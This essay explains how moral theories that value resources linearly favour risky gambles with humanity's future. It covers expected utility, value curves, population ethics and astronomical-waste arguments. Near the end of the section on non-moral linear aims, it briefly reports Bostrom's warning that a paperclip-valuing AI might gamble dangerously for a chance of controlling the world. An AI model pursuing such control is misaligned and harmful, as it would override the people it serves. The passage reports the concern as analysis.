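# Linear returns to resources in impartial moral theories, and why they favour gambles with the future

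## How value, resources and risk are measured

Moral theories differ on how much good additional resources can do. For a total utilitarian, who judges outcomes by the sum of wellbeing in them, a civilisation with twice the matter and energy can be twice as good, and more resources can always add value. Most people's preferences about their own lives are almost fully satisfied by a comfortable share of resources, and a thousand times more would add little. This difference matters most under risk, especially when humanity's whole future is at stake.

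*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay on how good the future could get, describes a society called common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or nearby, all of them wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Suppose the choice is between having this society for certain and taking a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, in which a flourishing civilisation spans billions of galaxies, and extinction otherwise.

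Most people would presumably take the utopia and find the gamble reckless, but someone whose theory is linear in resources takes the gamble. A theory is linear in resources if the most value obtainable from a stock of resources grows in proportion to the stock. A civilisation billions of times larger can then be worth billions of times as much, and one part in 100,000 of that is still far more value than one solar system can hold. The two choosers may agree on every fact, including the odds, but they disagree about how value increases with resources.

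### How large the prize is

The affectable universe is the part of the universe that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach or influence. The philosopher Toby Ord coined the term and calculated the region's size in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Nothing travels faster than light, so we can never reach or influence those galaxies, which make up more than 95% of the galaxies that astronomers can now observe.

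Ord estimates that there are about 20 billion galaxies inside the boundary (his calculation gives 17.5 billion, which he rounds up to reflect the uncertainty) and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the same galaxy count. Galaxies vary enormously in size, so counting them is a crude measure of resources, but the differences roughly average out over distances this large.

These figures are upper bounds. Reachable volume grows with the cube of travel speed, so ships travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could reach only a thousandth as much, or about 20 million galaxies. About 98% of the matter is either dark matter or very thin gas between the galaxies, and Ord thinks it may be impossible to use either. He also assumes the standard cosmological model, and the limits would be different if the universe's expansion were not accelerating. Even a drastic discount changes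 little for the choice above, because 20 million galaxies would still contain something like 10^18 to 10^20 stars, compared with one in common-sense utopia.

### Expected utility

Comparing a sure thing with a gamble takes a list of the possible outcomes, a probability for each, and a number for how good each one is. The rule that assigns those numbers is a value function (economists usually say "utility function"). Multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add up the results, and you have the gamble's expected value:

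expected value = p₁ × v(outcome 1) + p₂ × v(outcome 2) + …

Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice under risk, tells an agent to choose the option for which this sum is greatest.

Ranking outcomes doesn't show how far apart they are in value. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring these distances by the gambles a person would accept. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), a traveller likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. The odds of a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam are varied until she has no preference between the lottery and Bangkok for certain. If that happens when Cardiff has a 3/4 chance, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff in value. On a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, Bangkok scores 0.75.

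The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary. Setting Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 would put Bangkok at 4 and represent the same preferences, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. The ratios between the gaps stay fixed.

Moorhouse and MacAskill measure whole futures in this way. They set extinction at 0 and a "best feasible future" at 1, meaning roughly what humanity would achieve if things went better than in 99.99% of the ways they could go. A future has a value above 0.5 exactly when getting it for certain is better than a coin flip between the best feasible future and extinction. This standard is demanding, and it gives "half as good" a more exact meaning than it has in ordinary speech. Saying that common-sense utopia has less than half the value of the best feasible future means that one should give it up for that coin flip.

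Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such numbers exist for anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions. *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, Stefánsson's survey of the theory and its critics, describes them. The person must be able to compare any two gambles, and her preferences must not be circular. When two gambles share a component, that component must not affect which she prefers. Her preferences must also be continuous, which means that, given a good, a middling and a bad outcome, she finds some gamble between the good and the bad exactly as attractive as getting the middling one for certain.

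Philosophers have disputed most of these requirements. Some people say that no odds would induce them to risk their lives for £10, which would violate continuity. Stefánsson replies that the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a £10 note. The requirement that everything be comparable is harder to defend. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some reasonable moral views violate it, and they leave those views out of their analysis.

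For anyone who accepts the conditions, continuity implies that some chance of the galaxy-spanning civilisation, with extinction otherwise, is exactly as good as the guaranteed common-sense utopia in the opening choice. This chance is the break-even probability. It may be 90% for one person and far below 0.001% for another, but both must accept the gamble if the odds are good enough.

### Four curves

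The idea that value need not rise in proportion to quantity is old. In 1738 the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, imagined a very poor man who has a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket's average payout is 10,000 ducats, but Bernoulli thought the man would be sensible to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. He proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already has, which makes utility a logarithm of wealth. On this formula, selling the ticket for 9,000 ducats raises the expected utility of an owner whose other wealth is below 40,500, and buying it at that price raises the expected utility of anyone with more than 49,500.

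This is the classic statement of diminishing returns: each further unit adds less value than the one before. It isn't the only curve with that property. Bernoulli closed his paper with a letter of 1728 in which Gabriel Cramer, another Swiss mathematician, had tried two alternatives on a coin-tossing game with an infinite average payout, for which no sensible person would pay even 20 ducats. Cramer first supposed that sums above about 17 million ducats are all equally good, and then that value grows with the square root of money. So the eighteenth century already had close relatives of all four curves below, in which x is the quantity of resources:

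- **Linear**, v = x. Twice the resources have twice the value.
- **Square root**, v = √x. Doubling the value takes four times the resources.
- **Logarithmic**, v = ln(1+x). At large quantities, each doubling of resources adds about the same fixed amount of value. There is still no ceiling.
- **Bounded**, v = 1 − e^(−x/k). Value approaches 1 and never reaches it. The constant k sets the pace: k units give 63% of the maximum, and 3k units give 95%.

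All four functions are strictly increasing, so they give the same ranking of certain quantities, with more always better. They differ only in how they rank gambles. Suppose k = 1 and the choice is between 1 unit for certain and a 50% chance of 3 units, otherwise nothing.

| Value curve | Value of 1 unit for certain | Expected value of the gamble | Better option | Break-even chance of 3 units | Break-even chance of 1,000 units |
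|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1.5 | Gamble | 33% | 0.1% |
| √x | 1 | 0.87 | Sure unit | 58% | 3.2% |
| ln(1+x) | 0.69 | 0.69 | Equally good | 50% | 10% |
| 1 − e^(−x) | 0.63 | 0.48 | Sure unit | 67% | 63% |

The figures in the break-even columns are the value of the sure unit divided by the value of the prize. The linear curve is risk-neutral in resources, meaning that only the average number of units counts, and the gamble's average is 1.5. The other three curves are risk-averse in resources, meaning that a sure quantity is better than a gamble with the same average. Good enough odds can still make up for the risk, and on the logarithmic curve these odds are just good enough to make the two options equal.

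The last column shows how much the gap between the curves widens as the prize grows. When the prize is 1,000 units, a 1% chance of winning it is well above break-even on the linear curve and well below it on the other three. On the bounded curve, the break-even chance never falls below 63%, however large the prize, because the first unit already provides 63% of the maximum possible value.

That figure depends heavily on k. If k is 100, one unit covers very little of the distance to the ceiling, the curve is almost straight over the first few units, and the original gamble wins by 0.0148 to 0.0100. The gamble loses once k falls below a threshold slightly above 2. Someone who knows only that a theory has a ceiling therefore knows rather little about which gambles it favours. They also need to know how close the available resources would bring us to that ceiling.

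Whether the square root or the logarithm requires better odds depends on the size of the prize. The square root does for a prize of 3 units, and the logarithm does for a prize of 1,000. The economists Kenneth Arrow and John Pratt developed measures of risk aversion in the 1960s to describe differences like this. Zeckhauser and Keeler (1970), in *Another Type of Risk Aversion*, give Pratt's formula, −v″(x)/v′(x), which is the rate at which the curve bends at a point divided by its slope there. Dividing by the slope removes the effect of the arbitrary units of value. The linear curve scores 0 everywhere, the square root 1/(2x) and the logarithm 1/(1+x). The square root has the higher score below one unit, and the logarithm has the higher score above it.

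The bounded curve has an absolute risk aversion of 1/k at every point. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion, and it means that adding the same quantity to every outcome never changes the choice. Suppose the chooser already has 1,000 units and is offered either one more for certain or an even chance of three more. On the square-root and logarithmic curves the gamble is now better, because both curves are almost straight between 1,000 and 1,003 units. On the bounded curve the sure unit is still better, by the same proportion as before.

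### Three relations that are easy to confuse

So far this report has used "value" both for a man's enjoyment of his ducats and for the worth of a civilisation. Three separate relations connect a stock of resources to a decision, and people use "diminishing returns" and "risk aversion" loosely for all of them.

One relationship, which Bernoulli studied, is between a person's resources and their wellbeing. Diminishing returns are hard to deny here, because the same food matters more to a hungry person than to someone who is well fed.

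Another relates everyone's wellbeing to the overall value of an outcome. The total view adds up the wellbeing, while rival theories of population combine it differently. Each person's curve can bend sharply while the total rises in a straight line. A second house does less for its owner than the first, but a second planet of happy people adds as much to the total as the first. Adding up wellbeing also requires a common scale for different people, which preferences between gambles don't supply. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two travellers might make identical choices among the three cities even if one would love Cardiff and the other merely finds it the least bad option.

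The last relation is between value and choice under risk. Effective Altruism Concepts, an online glossary, reserves the term "pure" risk aversion for cases where an agent prefers safe options even when a risky one offers more, on average, of what the agent values. This differs from finding the third unit of a resource less useful than the first. Pure risk aversion also conflicts with expected utility theory, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion as one of the four major challenges to that theory.

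Von Neumann and Morgenstern define value by preferences between gambles. Pure risk aversion can't arise under that definition, because the curve already includes any reluctance to gamble. It is a separate question only when value has an independent measure, such as a sum of wellbeing. Total utilitarians have such a measure, but their claim that a larger sum is better doesn't determine how to rank gambles, since all four curves rank guaranteed sums in the same order. The total view supports the gamble on the galaxies only with the further claim that gambles should be ranked by their *expected* sum.

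Suppose Ada, Ben and Carla all turn down the even chance of 3 units and keep the sure one. Ada would spend the units on herself and has little use for a third unit. Ben would spend them on creating happy lives, but he thinks such lives add less value when there are already many. Carla thinks 3 units would do three times as much good as 1, but she is unwilling to run an even risk of ending up with nothing. Ada might well change her mind if someone pointed out that she could give the extra units to people who need them, but this would not sway Ben or Carla.

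## Why impartial theories value resources linearly and most people do not

Ada turned down the gamble because she had run out of things to buy for herself. A total utilitarian never runs out of uses for resources, because the next unit can always support another happy life. The same reasoning applies to several other theories.

### The replication argument

Suppose a civilisation is using its resources as well as it can, and it then acquires a second stock of the same size. It could use the second stock to build a replica of everything it has already built. If the replica is as valuable as the original, doubling the resources has at least doubled the value, and this is so however large the first stock was. The argument has four premises:

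1. Another equally good life adds an equal amount of value.
2. It makes no difference where or when the life takes place.
3. A copy counts as much as the original.
4. Further lives cost about the same to create.

A civilisation with twice the resources might do better than copy itself. It might, for example, do research whose results everyone can use, and so produce more than twice the value. But if there is any limit to the value that a unit of matter and energy can produce, these gains run out. Value per unit then levels off, and at large scales total value grows almost in proportion to resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore describe linear theories as ones on which, at large enough scales, each parcel of resources adds to the total independently of the rest. They argue that some single arrangement must then yield the most value per unit of resources, and that the best possible future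 repeats it as often as it can. The arrangement might be a planet with a very long history, or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

The reason to accept the premise about equal value is that a happy life is just as good for the person living it whether she has a thousand contemporaries or a trillion. Ben rejects the premise because he thinks happy lives add less value when there are already many. To apply his view, he has to know how many lives there are, and it isn't obvious whether he should count people who died in ancient Egypt or beings in galaxies we will never see. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, raise this problem for what they call timid approaches, which permit passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Ben's view is timid if the value of extra lives shrinks fast enough to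 put a ceiling on total value. Events in remote regions of space and time can then change which action is best here, even though we can't affect those regions. Ben might accept this implication, though it is awkward for him.

The same premise holds even when societies interact. A replica next door might trade with the original, go to war with it, or make its citizens envious, and in each case the second society would add more or less value than the first did. But the lives would then no longer be equally good, so these cases only refute the assumption that one can build the replica without disturbing the original. Distance mostly prevents such interactions, since a message would take 2.5 million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy. Egalitarians may still care about inequality between societies that never meet, but an exact replica of an equal society doesn't create any.

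The premise about place and time fails for anyone who discounts future wellbeing. At a rate of 1% a year, a life lived 1,000 years from now counts for about 1/21,000 of a life lived today. The total value also approaches a ceiling however far settlers travel, because the number of galaxies they can reach grows with the cube of their travelling time, while the discounted value of a life falls exponentially. Impartial theories rule out discounting wellbeing by definition, since they give equal weight to equal interests whenever people live.

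The claim that each copy counts is hardest to defend for exact duplicates. Suppose a conscious digital mind is running on one computer and someone starts an identical run on another. The view that the second run adds nothing, because the universe already contains that exact experience, is much less appealing if the experience is agony. It would also make the importance of your own pain depend on whether somebody in a distant galaxy is having exactly the same pain.

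The replication argument doesn't require exact copies, only further lives that are equally good. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, estimate that the stars within reach could support something like 10^35 biological human lives over the remaining lifetime of the universe, or at least 10^58 if the minds ran on computers. Just 193 independent yes-or-no differences are enough to make 10^58 lives all distinct. Differences that small won't satisfy someone who values variety for its own sake. That is a more serious objection, and it can lead to a theory with diminishing returns to resources.

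The shape of the curve depends heavily on the remaining premise, about the resources each life requires. If the tenth life required ten times as much as the first, the hundredth a hundred times as much, and so on, then creating n lives would require about n²/2 times as much as the first. A stock of R times the first life's requirement would support roughly √(2R) lives, and value would follow the square-root curve. Once people have settled at a distant star, its energy can support as many lives as the same energy anywhere else. Settlers would go to the nearest stars first, and more distant ones are harder to reach, but that only makes resources harder to acquire.

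The resources needed to produce a given amount of welfare could also fall. Shulman and Bostrom (2021), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe several ways in which digital minds might get more benefit than humans from each unit of resources. If a civilisation discovered how to create such minds, value would still rise linearly with resources, but at a higher rate, because the civilisation could replicate them.

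### More people or richer people

Copying a whole civilisation does not determine how it should divide its resources. We can use a small model to work this out, and to see how a theory can be linear in resources even though no one's own wellbeing is.

Let R be the stock of resources and n the number of people. Each person gets an equal share, c = R/n, and has wellbeing w(c). (Equal shares are best here because each person has diminishing returns.) The total is

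total wellbeing = n × w(R/n)

Since n = R/c, this is the same as

total wellbeing = R × w(c)/c

R now appears only as a multiplier, so the share c* that maximises w(c)/c is the same for a village as for a galaxy. The most wellbeing obtainable is therefore R × w(c*)/c*, which is a fixed number times R.

Take w(c) = √c − 1 as an example. Someone with 1 unit has a life that is neither good nor bad, and someone with less has a life worse than nothing. With 400 units to divide, the options include these:

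| Units per person | People | Wellbeing of each | Total wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 200 | 0.41 | 83 |
| 4 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 16 | 25 | 3 | 75 |
| 400 | 1 | 19 | 19 |

The best share is c* = 4, and the total is then R/4. At that share, an extra unit adds about a quarter of a point of wellbeing whether it goes to someone who already exists or towards creating another person. Below 4 units it is better to make people richer, and above 4 it is better to create more people.

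The "− 1" in the formula accounts for the resources a person needs before their life is worth living. Without it, the total would be √(nR), which keeps growing as the same resources are spread over more people, so there would be no best population size.

When R rises from 400 to 1,600, total wellbeing increases more in a population that can grow than in one fixed at 100. In the fixed population, each person's share rises from 4 to 16 units and their wellbeing from 1 to 3, so the total triples from 100 to 300. If the population can grow, the total is highest with 400 people at 4 units each, and it quadruples from 100 to 400. The gap widens as R rises further. At 40,000 units, the fixed population reaches a total of 1,900 and the growing one reaches 10,000.

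A total utilitarian can therefore be cautious about one kind of gamble and not about another, even with the same curve for personal wellbeing. If each of the 100 people were offered an even chance of ending up with 1 unit or 7 units instead of their 4, the average share would stay the same, but expected wellbeing per person would fall from 1 to 0.82, so the total utilitarian would refuse. Suppose instead that the whole society were offered a 30% chance of having 1,600 units, with extinction otherwise. If the population has to stay at 100, the expected total wellbeing is 90, which is worse than the current total of 100. If the population can grow, the expected total is 120 and the gamble is better.

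Linear returns therefore depend on having enough time and freedom to create new people. Over a few years the population is roughly fixed and extra wealth mostly makes existing people richer, so a total utilitarian planning over that period also faces diminishing returns.

### Which theories of population are linear

Some people who aren't total utilitarians also reach this result. Philosophers have proposed various rules for comparing populations of different sizes, and we can test them with the same model.

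On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its wellbeing exceeds some positive threshold, and it subtracts value if its wellbeing falls below that. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, so they apply a function with diminishing returns to each person's wellbeing before adding up the results. The average view ranks outcomes by wellbeing per person. Variable-value views combine the total and average views, so extra lives matter a lot in a small population and very little in a large one.

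The table uses the same function, w(c) = √c − 1. It sets the critical level at 1, uses the square root of wellbeing for the prioritarian view, and uses one simple formula of the many possible for the variable-value view. The arrows show the change as resources rise from 400 to 1,600.

| Theory | Quantity to maximise | Best population | Value | Growth in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | n × w | 100 → 400 | 100 → 400 | ×4 |
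| Critical-level | n × (w − 1) | 25 → 100 | 50 → 200 | ×4 |
| Prioritarian | n × √w | 225 → 900 | 130 → 520 | ×4 |
| Variable-value | w × 100n/(n + 100) | 38 → 61 | 62 → 156 | ×2.5 |
| Average | w | 1 → 1 | 19 → 39 | ×2.1 |

The values in different rows have no common scale, so only the growth rates are comparable. The top three theories are linear because each gives every life a score that depends only on how that life goes, then adds up the scores. The derivation is the same with this score in place of w(c).

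These three theories still disagree about what the best future looks like. The critical-level view calls for a quarter as many people as the total view, with 16 units each. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a future full of happy but very short-lived beings might even have negative value on a critical-level view. The prioritarian view favours many people with modest lives, at about 1.8 units each, because its concave curve makes the early gains in a person's wellbeing count for more. Since the curve applies to each life separately, total value still rises linearly with the number of such lives.

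The average view isn't linear, because adding a replica of a society doesn't change its average wellbeing. More resources can help only by making people richer, and in the model the best outcome is, absurdly, to give everything to one person. (Average views work differently when there are many other people whom our choices can't affect.) The variable-value formula behaves like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. The best population never exceeds 100, however many resources there are, so once resources are large enough, quadrupling them only doubles the value.

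Ben's view belongs to the variable-value family, so an impartial theory need not be linear. Linearity depends on the further premise that each extra life adds as much value as the last.

### Harsanyi's argument for adding up wellbeing

One might hope for an independent reason to add up people's wellbeing, and the economist John Harsanyi offered one in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Economists of the time had largely lost faith in the idea of social welfare as a sum of utilities that anyone could measure and compare. Abram Bergson had suggested replacing it with whatever function of economic and social conditions a person's own values recommended. Harsanyi derived a sum from assumptions that look much weaker:

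- Each person's preferences meet the conditions of expected utility theory.
- Moral preferences about society as a whole meet them too.
- If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, the two are equally good for society.

These premises imply that the value of a social outcome is a weighted sum of individual utilities. To see why, suppose Ada and Ben can each end up with a utility of 0 or 1, depending on a coin toss. Under one policy, heads gives 1 to Ada alone and tails gives 1 to Ben alone. Under another, heads gives 1 to both and tails gives nothing to either. Each has an even chance of getting 1 under either policy, so both are indifferent, and the policies must be equally good for society. If a win for Ada alone is as good as a win for Ben alone, then a win for both must be exactly twice as good as a win for one, so Ben's gain counts just as much when Ada has also gained.

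An egalitarian will object that the policies aren't equally good, because one is certain to leave Ada and Ben unequal and the other never does. This is probably the most promising objection to the argument.

Even if the theorem succeeds, it allows different people's utility to have different weights, whereas the replication argument requires equal weights. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, an online explanation of the theorem, compares unequal weights to an election in which some people's votes count for more. Equal weights require a further assumption. Harsanyi thought that impartiality supplied it, because someone with an equal chance of being in anyone's place would rank societies by the mean of everyone's utility.

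The theorem also uses von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, which reflect people's caution about gambles as well as their wellbeing. So it doesn't show that the numbers we should add up are amounts of wellbeing.

More importantly, the theorem compares outcomes for the same group of people. While the group stays the same, ranking outcomes by the mean and by the sum gives the same result. Once its size can change, ranking by the mean is the average view, which isn't linear in resources. The condition about indifference also gives little guidance about people who exist under only one option, since they have no preferences if they never exist. Harsanyi's argument thus supports adding up benefits to a given population, but it doesn't show that a second planet of happy people is as valuable as the first.

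### What most people want

Most people's own preferences don't follow the replication argument. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described ordinary selfish preferences as "relatively resource-satiable" and several prominent ethical theories as linear in resources. The observable universe has more than one galaxy for every living person. Most people, he thought, would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion galaxies, whereas a utilitarian is indifferent between the two.

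It takes less than a galaxy to satisfy most people. Bostrom suggested in a footnote that most people would prefer a billionth of the Earth's resources to a one-in-a-billion chance of owning the whole planet. He didn't survey anyone, but his guesses fit familiar behaviour. People don't usually stake everything they own on a coin flip that would double it, and states don't usually risk all their territory for a 10% chance of having ten times as much.

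The same seems to be true of power. Bostrom and colleagues think that most people would rather be sure of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. They also suggest that a large economy could satisfy personal wants with a small share of its output. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output would give everyone alive an income of $40,000 a year. That takes about six doublings, which is very little growth compared with what the resources of 10^18 stars could support.

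People may be satiable today partly because the very rich have so little left to buy. Bostrom observes that a billionaire doesn't live a thousand times longer than a millionaire. If people could live as digital minds, a thousand times the money might buy a thousand times the computing power and a subjective life longer in proportion, and unlimited greed would make more sense than it does today. Physics would still limit how much life money could buy, because a person who remembers her past and builds on it has to live her life in sequence, and no computer can perform unlimited steps in sequence. Signals take longer to cross a larger computer, and quantum effects limit how small its parts can be.

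Extra years might have diminishing value even without such limits. Bostrom thinks most people would choose 2,000 extra years of life for certain over a one-in-ten chance of 30,000, with every year equally good. Someone who valued extra years linearly would take the gamble if the chance were above 6.7%, while someone who valued them on the square-root curve would need a chance of at least 26%.

Attachment to particular people and places also limits what resources can do. A mother wants her own daughter to do well, and an exact copy of the daughter on another planet is no substitute, even though the copy might have an equally good life. Nor is a replica of the town where she grew up a substitute for the town itself. Once the people and places she loves are safe and thriving, further resources can do little more for them. People can have these attachments without believing they would survive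 impartial scrutiny. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) describes someone buying a birthday present for their partner who suspects that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they could no longer justify giving their partner's interests any special weight. That suspicion probably wouldn't lead many people to return the present.

Many people are also insensitive to scale. They care about strangers and future generations, but their concern hardly changes when the number of beneficiaries goes from a hundred billion to a hundred billion billion. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that most people don't find it intuitive that adding people makes a society better, even if all the extra people would be glad to be alive. The citizens of common-sense utopia would have no reason to notice that their society was small, because making it larger wouldn't make any of them better off.

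This insensitivity has two possible sources. People may react in the same way to 10^18 lives and 10^20 lives because they can't picture the difference, in which case their reaction is poor evidence about value. But someone might understand the numbers and still judge that a good world of modest size already achieves most of what matters. That is a substantive moral view, and the limits of human imagination don't refute it.

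### Linear aims that are not moral

For present-day people, it may be roughly right that selfish aims are satiable and moral aims are linear. One possible consequence is that people spend a larger share of their resources on moral aims as they grow richer. But the generalisation isn't true by definition. The average and variable-value views are moral theories that aren't linear, and many possible aims are linear without being moral.

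Forethought gives several examples. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss exactly twice as much as 1,000, or want 2,000 identical, blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000. Others might want to own as many galaxies as possible, like a coin collector, or to fill space with shrines to themselves, knowing that the shrines benefit nobody. These preferences are coherent, but they may be uncommon. Bostrom doubts that the average person would much value having multiple copies of themselves, and suspects that the value of further copies would diminish even for those who wanted some.

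A desire for status is insatiable in a different sense. If two rivals each want to own more galaxies than the other, no number of galaxies can satisfy them both. They are competing over shares of the total, so doubling what each owns makes neither better off, whereas someone with a linear aim gains from every increase.

The replication argument applies equally to paperclips and happy lives. For an agent that wants only as many paperclips as possible, another paperclip adds as much as the last, its location and date are irrelevant, a copy is as good as the original, and each one takes about the same resources to make. The four premises require the agent to value every instance of the thing being replicated, wherever it occurs, but they don't require that thing to be good.

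Bostrom uses paperclips as an example of what an artificial intelligence might value if it lacked human motives. People and governments have diminishing returns to most resources, but Bostrom warns that an AI might not, and so might be more likely to take a dangerous gamble for a chance of controlling the world.

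## When a linear theory would stake the whole future and when it would not

How good the odds must be before such a gamble is worth taking depends on what the chooser would give up and what she might win. Let S be the value of the sure outcome and V the value of the prize, with extinction at zero. A chance p of the prize, with extinction otherwise, is then worth pV, so the break-even probability is

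p* = S / V

If value is linear, the break-even probability is the ratio of the resources humanity could have for certain to the resources it could win. Suppose humanity could have one galaxy for certain or gamble on getting all 20 billion galaxies in the affectable universe. The break-even probability is 1 in 20 billion, or 5×10⁻¹¹. A total utilitarian who was sure of a flourishing civilisation throughout the Milky Way should give it up for a one-in-ten-billion chance of getting all the galaxies, because that gamble has an expected value of two galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill add the condition that nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use. If aliens would do so anyway, humanity's winning would add less value, so the probability of winning would have to be higher.

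### A tiny chance and a moderate one

Common-sense utopia fills one solar system, and about 10²² stars are within reach. On a linear theory, the break-even probability for gambling common-sense utopia on a near-best future is therefore around 10⁻²², and a 0.001% chance is 10¹⁷ times higher. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this can look fanatical, and they count it among the reasons for thinking that value has a ceiling. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) appeals to a stronger intuition, that no future would be good enough to justify giving up common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of it and a 99.9% risk of painless extinction. If value is defined by which gambles are worth taking, this intuition implies a ceiling, because no future can then be more than 1,000 times as good as common-sense utopia.

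MacAskill argued that the problem goes beyond tiny probabilities in the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), a written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. He began with a one-in-10²² chance of an ideal society across all the stars, and said that no other problem for classical utilitarianism troubled him as much. The philosopher Tyler John asked whether he was simply rejecting fanaticism, the willingness to give up a large certain good for a tiny enough chance of an enormous one. MacAskill answered with a choice at ordinary odds, between a certain common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction.

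Under a linear theory, the sure utopia scores 1 and the gamble scores 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the gamble is better. The table gives the break-even chances for the four value curves, with one common-sense utopia as the unit of resources and any life elsewhere in the universe left out.

| Value curve | Score of the sure utopia | Score of a 10% chance of 20 utopias | Break-even chance of 20 utopias | Break-even chance of 10²² utopias |
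|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 2 | 5% | 10⁻²² |
| √x | 1 | 0.45 | 22% | 10⁻¹¹ |
| ln(1+x) | 0.69 | 0.30 | 23% | 1.4% |
| 1 − e^(−x) | 0.63 | 0.10 | 63% | 63% |

Under all three concave curves, the sure utopia scores higher than the 10% gamble. But under the square-root curve, the 0.001% chance of 10²² utopias scores a million, compared with 1 for the sure utopia. So diminishing returns alone don't ensure that common-sense utopia scores higher than a gamble with a large enough prize.

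Diminishing returns don't always rule out MacAskill's gamble, which offers a 10% chance of 20 utopias in place of one for certain. If value grows as x^a, the sure utopia is better only when the exponent a is below about 0.77. On the bounded curve, it's better only when the constant k, which sets how quickly value nears its ceiling, is below about 12 utopias. Someone who refuses the gamble is committed to the view that 20 utopias are less than ten times as good as one.

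### The cost of accepting and the cost of refusing

MacAskill reported that choosing the gamble seemed problematic, but he offered no argument. Lukas Gloor, another participant in the discussion, suggested a reason. Common-sense utopia ensures continuity for people who already exist, many of whom have goals that don't take many resources. Gloor thought other considerations might matter too, but shouldn't completely override what these people want. In the gamble, people alive today face a 90% chance of death and would gain little from the larger utopia's extra size.

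The danger to people now alive can't be the whole reason people refuse the gamble. Suppose extinction would come painlessly in 200 years, after everyone now alive had died of other causes. Many people would presumably still turn down the gamble. Their remaining reluctance must be about the size of the stakes, or about the thought of humanity ending.

Refusing to gamble also raises problems. John thought it would be very strange if morality favoured having 10¹² people but no more than that. Seth Herd, who isn't a utilitarian, argued that what is good for everyone has to be a linear sum of what is good for each person, and asked who counts for less if it isn't. Ben could reply that nobody in particular counts for less, and that only the value of *adding* people declines. This answers Herd's question, but Ben would then have to explain why the twentieth utopia matters less than the first when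 its citizens are just as happy. MacAskill agreed that theories with diminishing value are also "really problematic" and said he had no positive view that excited him.

The problem with refusing the gamble is clearer in a variation on the case, where 20 utopias already exist and a disaster threatens them all. One plan would certainly save a single utopia, chosen at random. The other has a 10% chance of saving all 20 and otherwise saves none. Each person has a 5% chance of survival under the safe plan and a 10% chance under the risky one, so everyone has reason to want the risky plan. But the three concave curves from the table all favour the safe plan when applied to the number of utopias saved. Choosing it would halve everyone's chance of survival, which would be hard to justify to any of them.

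The argument doesn't directly apply to MacAskill's case, because most citizens of the larger utopia don't yet exist, so their chances of survival can't be improved. People who already exist have reason to prefer the sure utopia. But the argument does show that a concave curve can conflict with the interests of everyone affected, and a defender of the curve has to explain why the survival of *some* civilisation is worth going against those interests.

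### Speed against safety

In the choices above, playing it safe means settling for a small civilisation. In other choices, it often just means reaching the same vast civilisation later, and a linear impartial theory then favours caution.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began by estimating how many potential lives are lost by delaying space colonisation. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If a civilisation used each star to power computers performing 10⁴² operations a second, and a human mind needs 10¹⁷, the supercluster could support about 10³⁸ minds at once. Each century of delay would then lose about 10³⁸ potential lives, or around 10²⁹ a second. Even if only biological humans are possible, with 10 billion of them around each star, the loss is more than 10 trillion potential lives a second.

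These figures seem to make an overwhelming case for speed. Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion, because galaxies last for billions of years, whereas we could plausibly speed up or delay expansion only by years or decades. He calculated that cutting the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. (Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.)

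The calculation is short. Suppose a civilisation could use its resources at a constant rate for T years, and a delay of d years raises its chance of survival from s to s + r. Waiting is better if

(s + r) × (T − d) > s × T

When survival is already likely, a delay is worthwhile roughly if the fraction of the future it loses, d/T, is smaller than the reduction in extinction risk, r. With T at a billion years and r at 1 percentage point, the longest worthwhile delay is about 10 million years. A delay of a century loses only one ten-millionth of the total, so it's worthwhile if it reduces extinction risk by more than 0.00001 percentage points.

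The theory favours this caution because it counts future lives fully and delay removes only a tiny fraction of them, not because it is linear. On a concave curve, losing a ten-millionth of the resources matters even less, so an impartial theory with diminishing returns would favour safety at least as strongly. Bostrom notes that the conclusion holds under some discounting of the future, and for theories that also value things like diversity, provided some significant part of the good still adds up across people.

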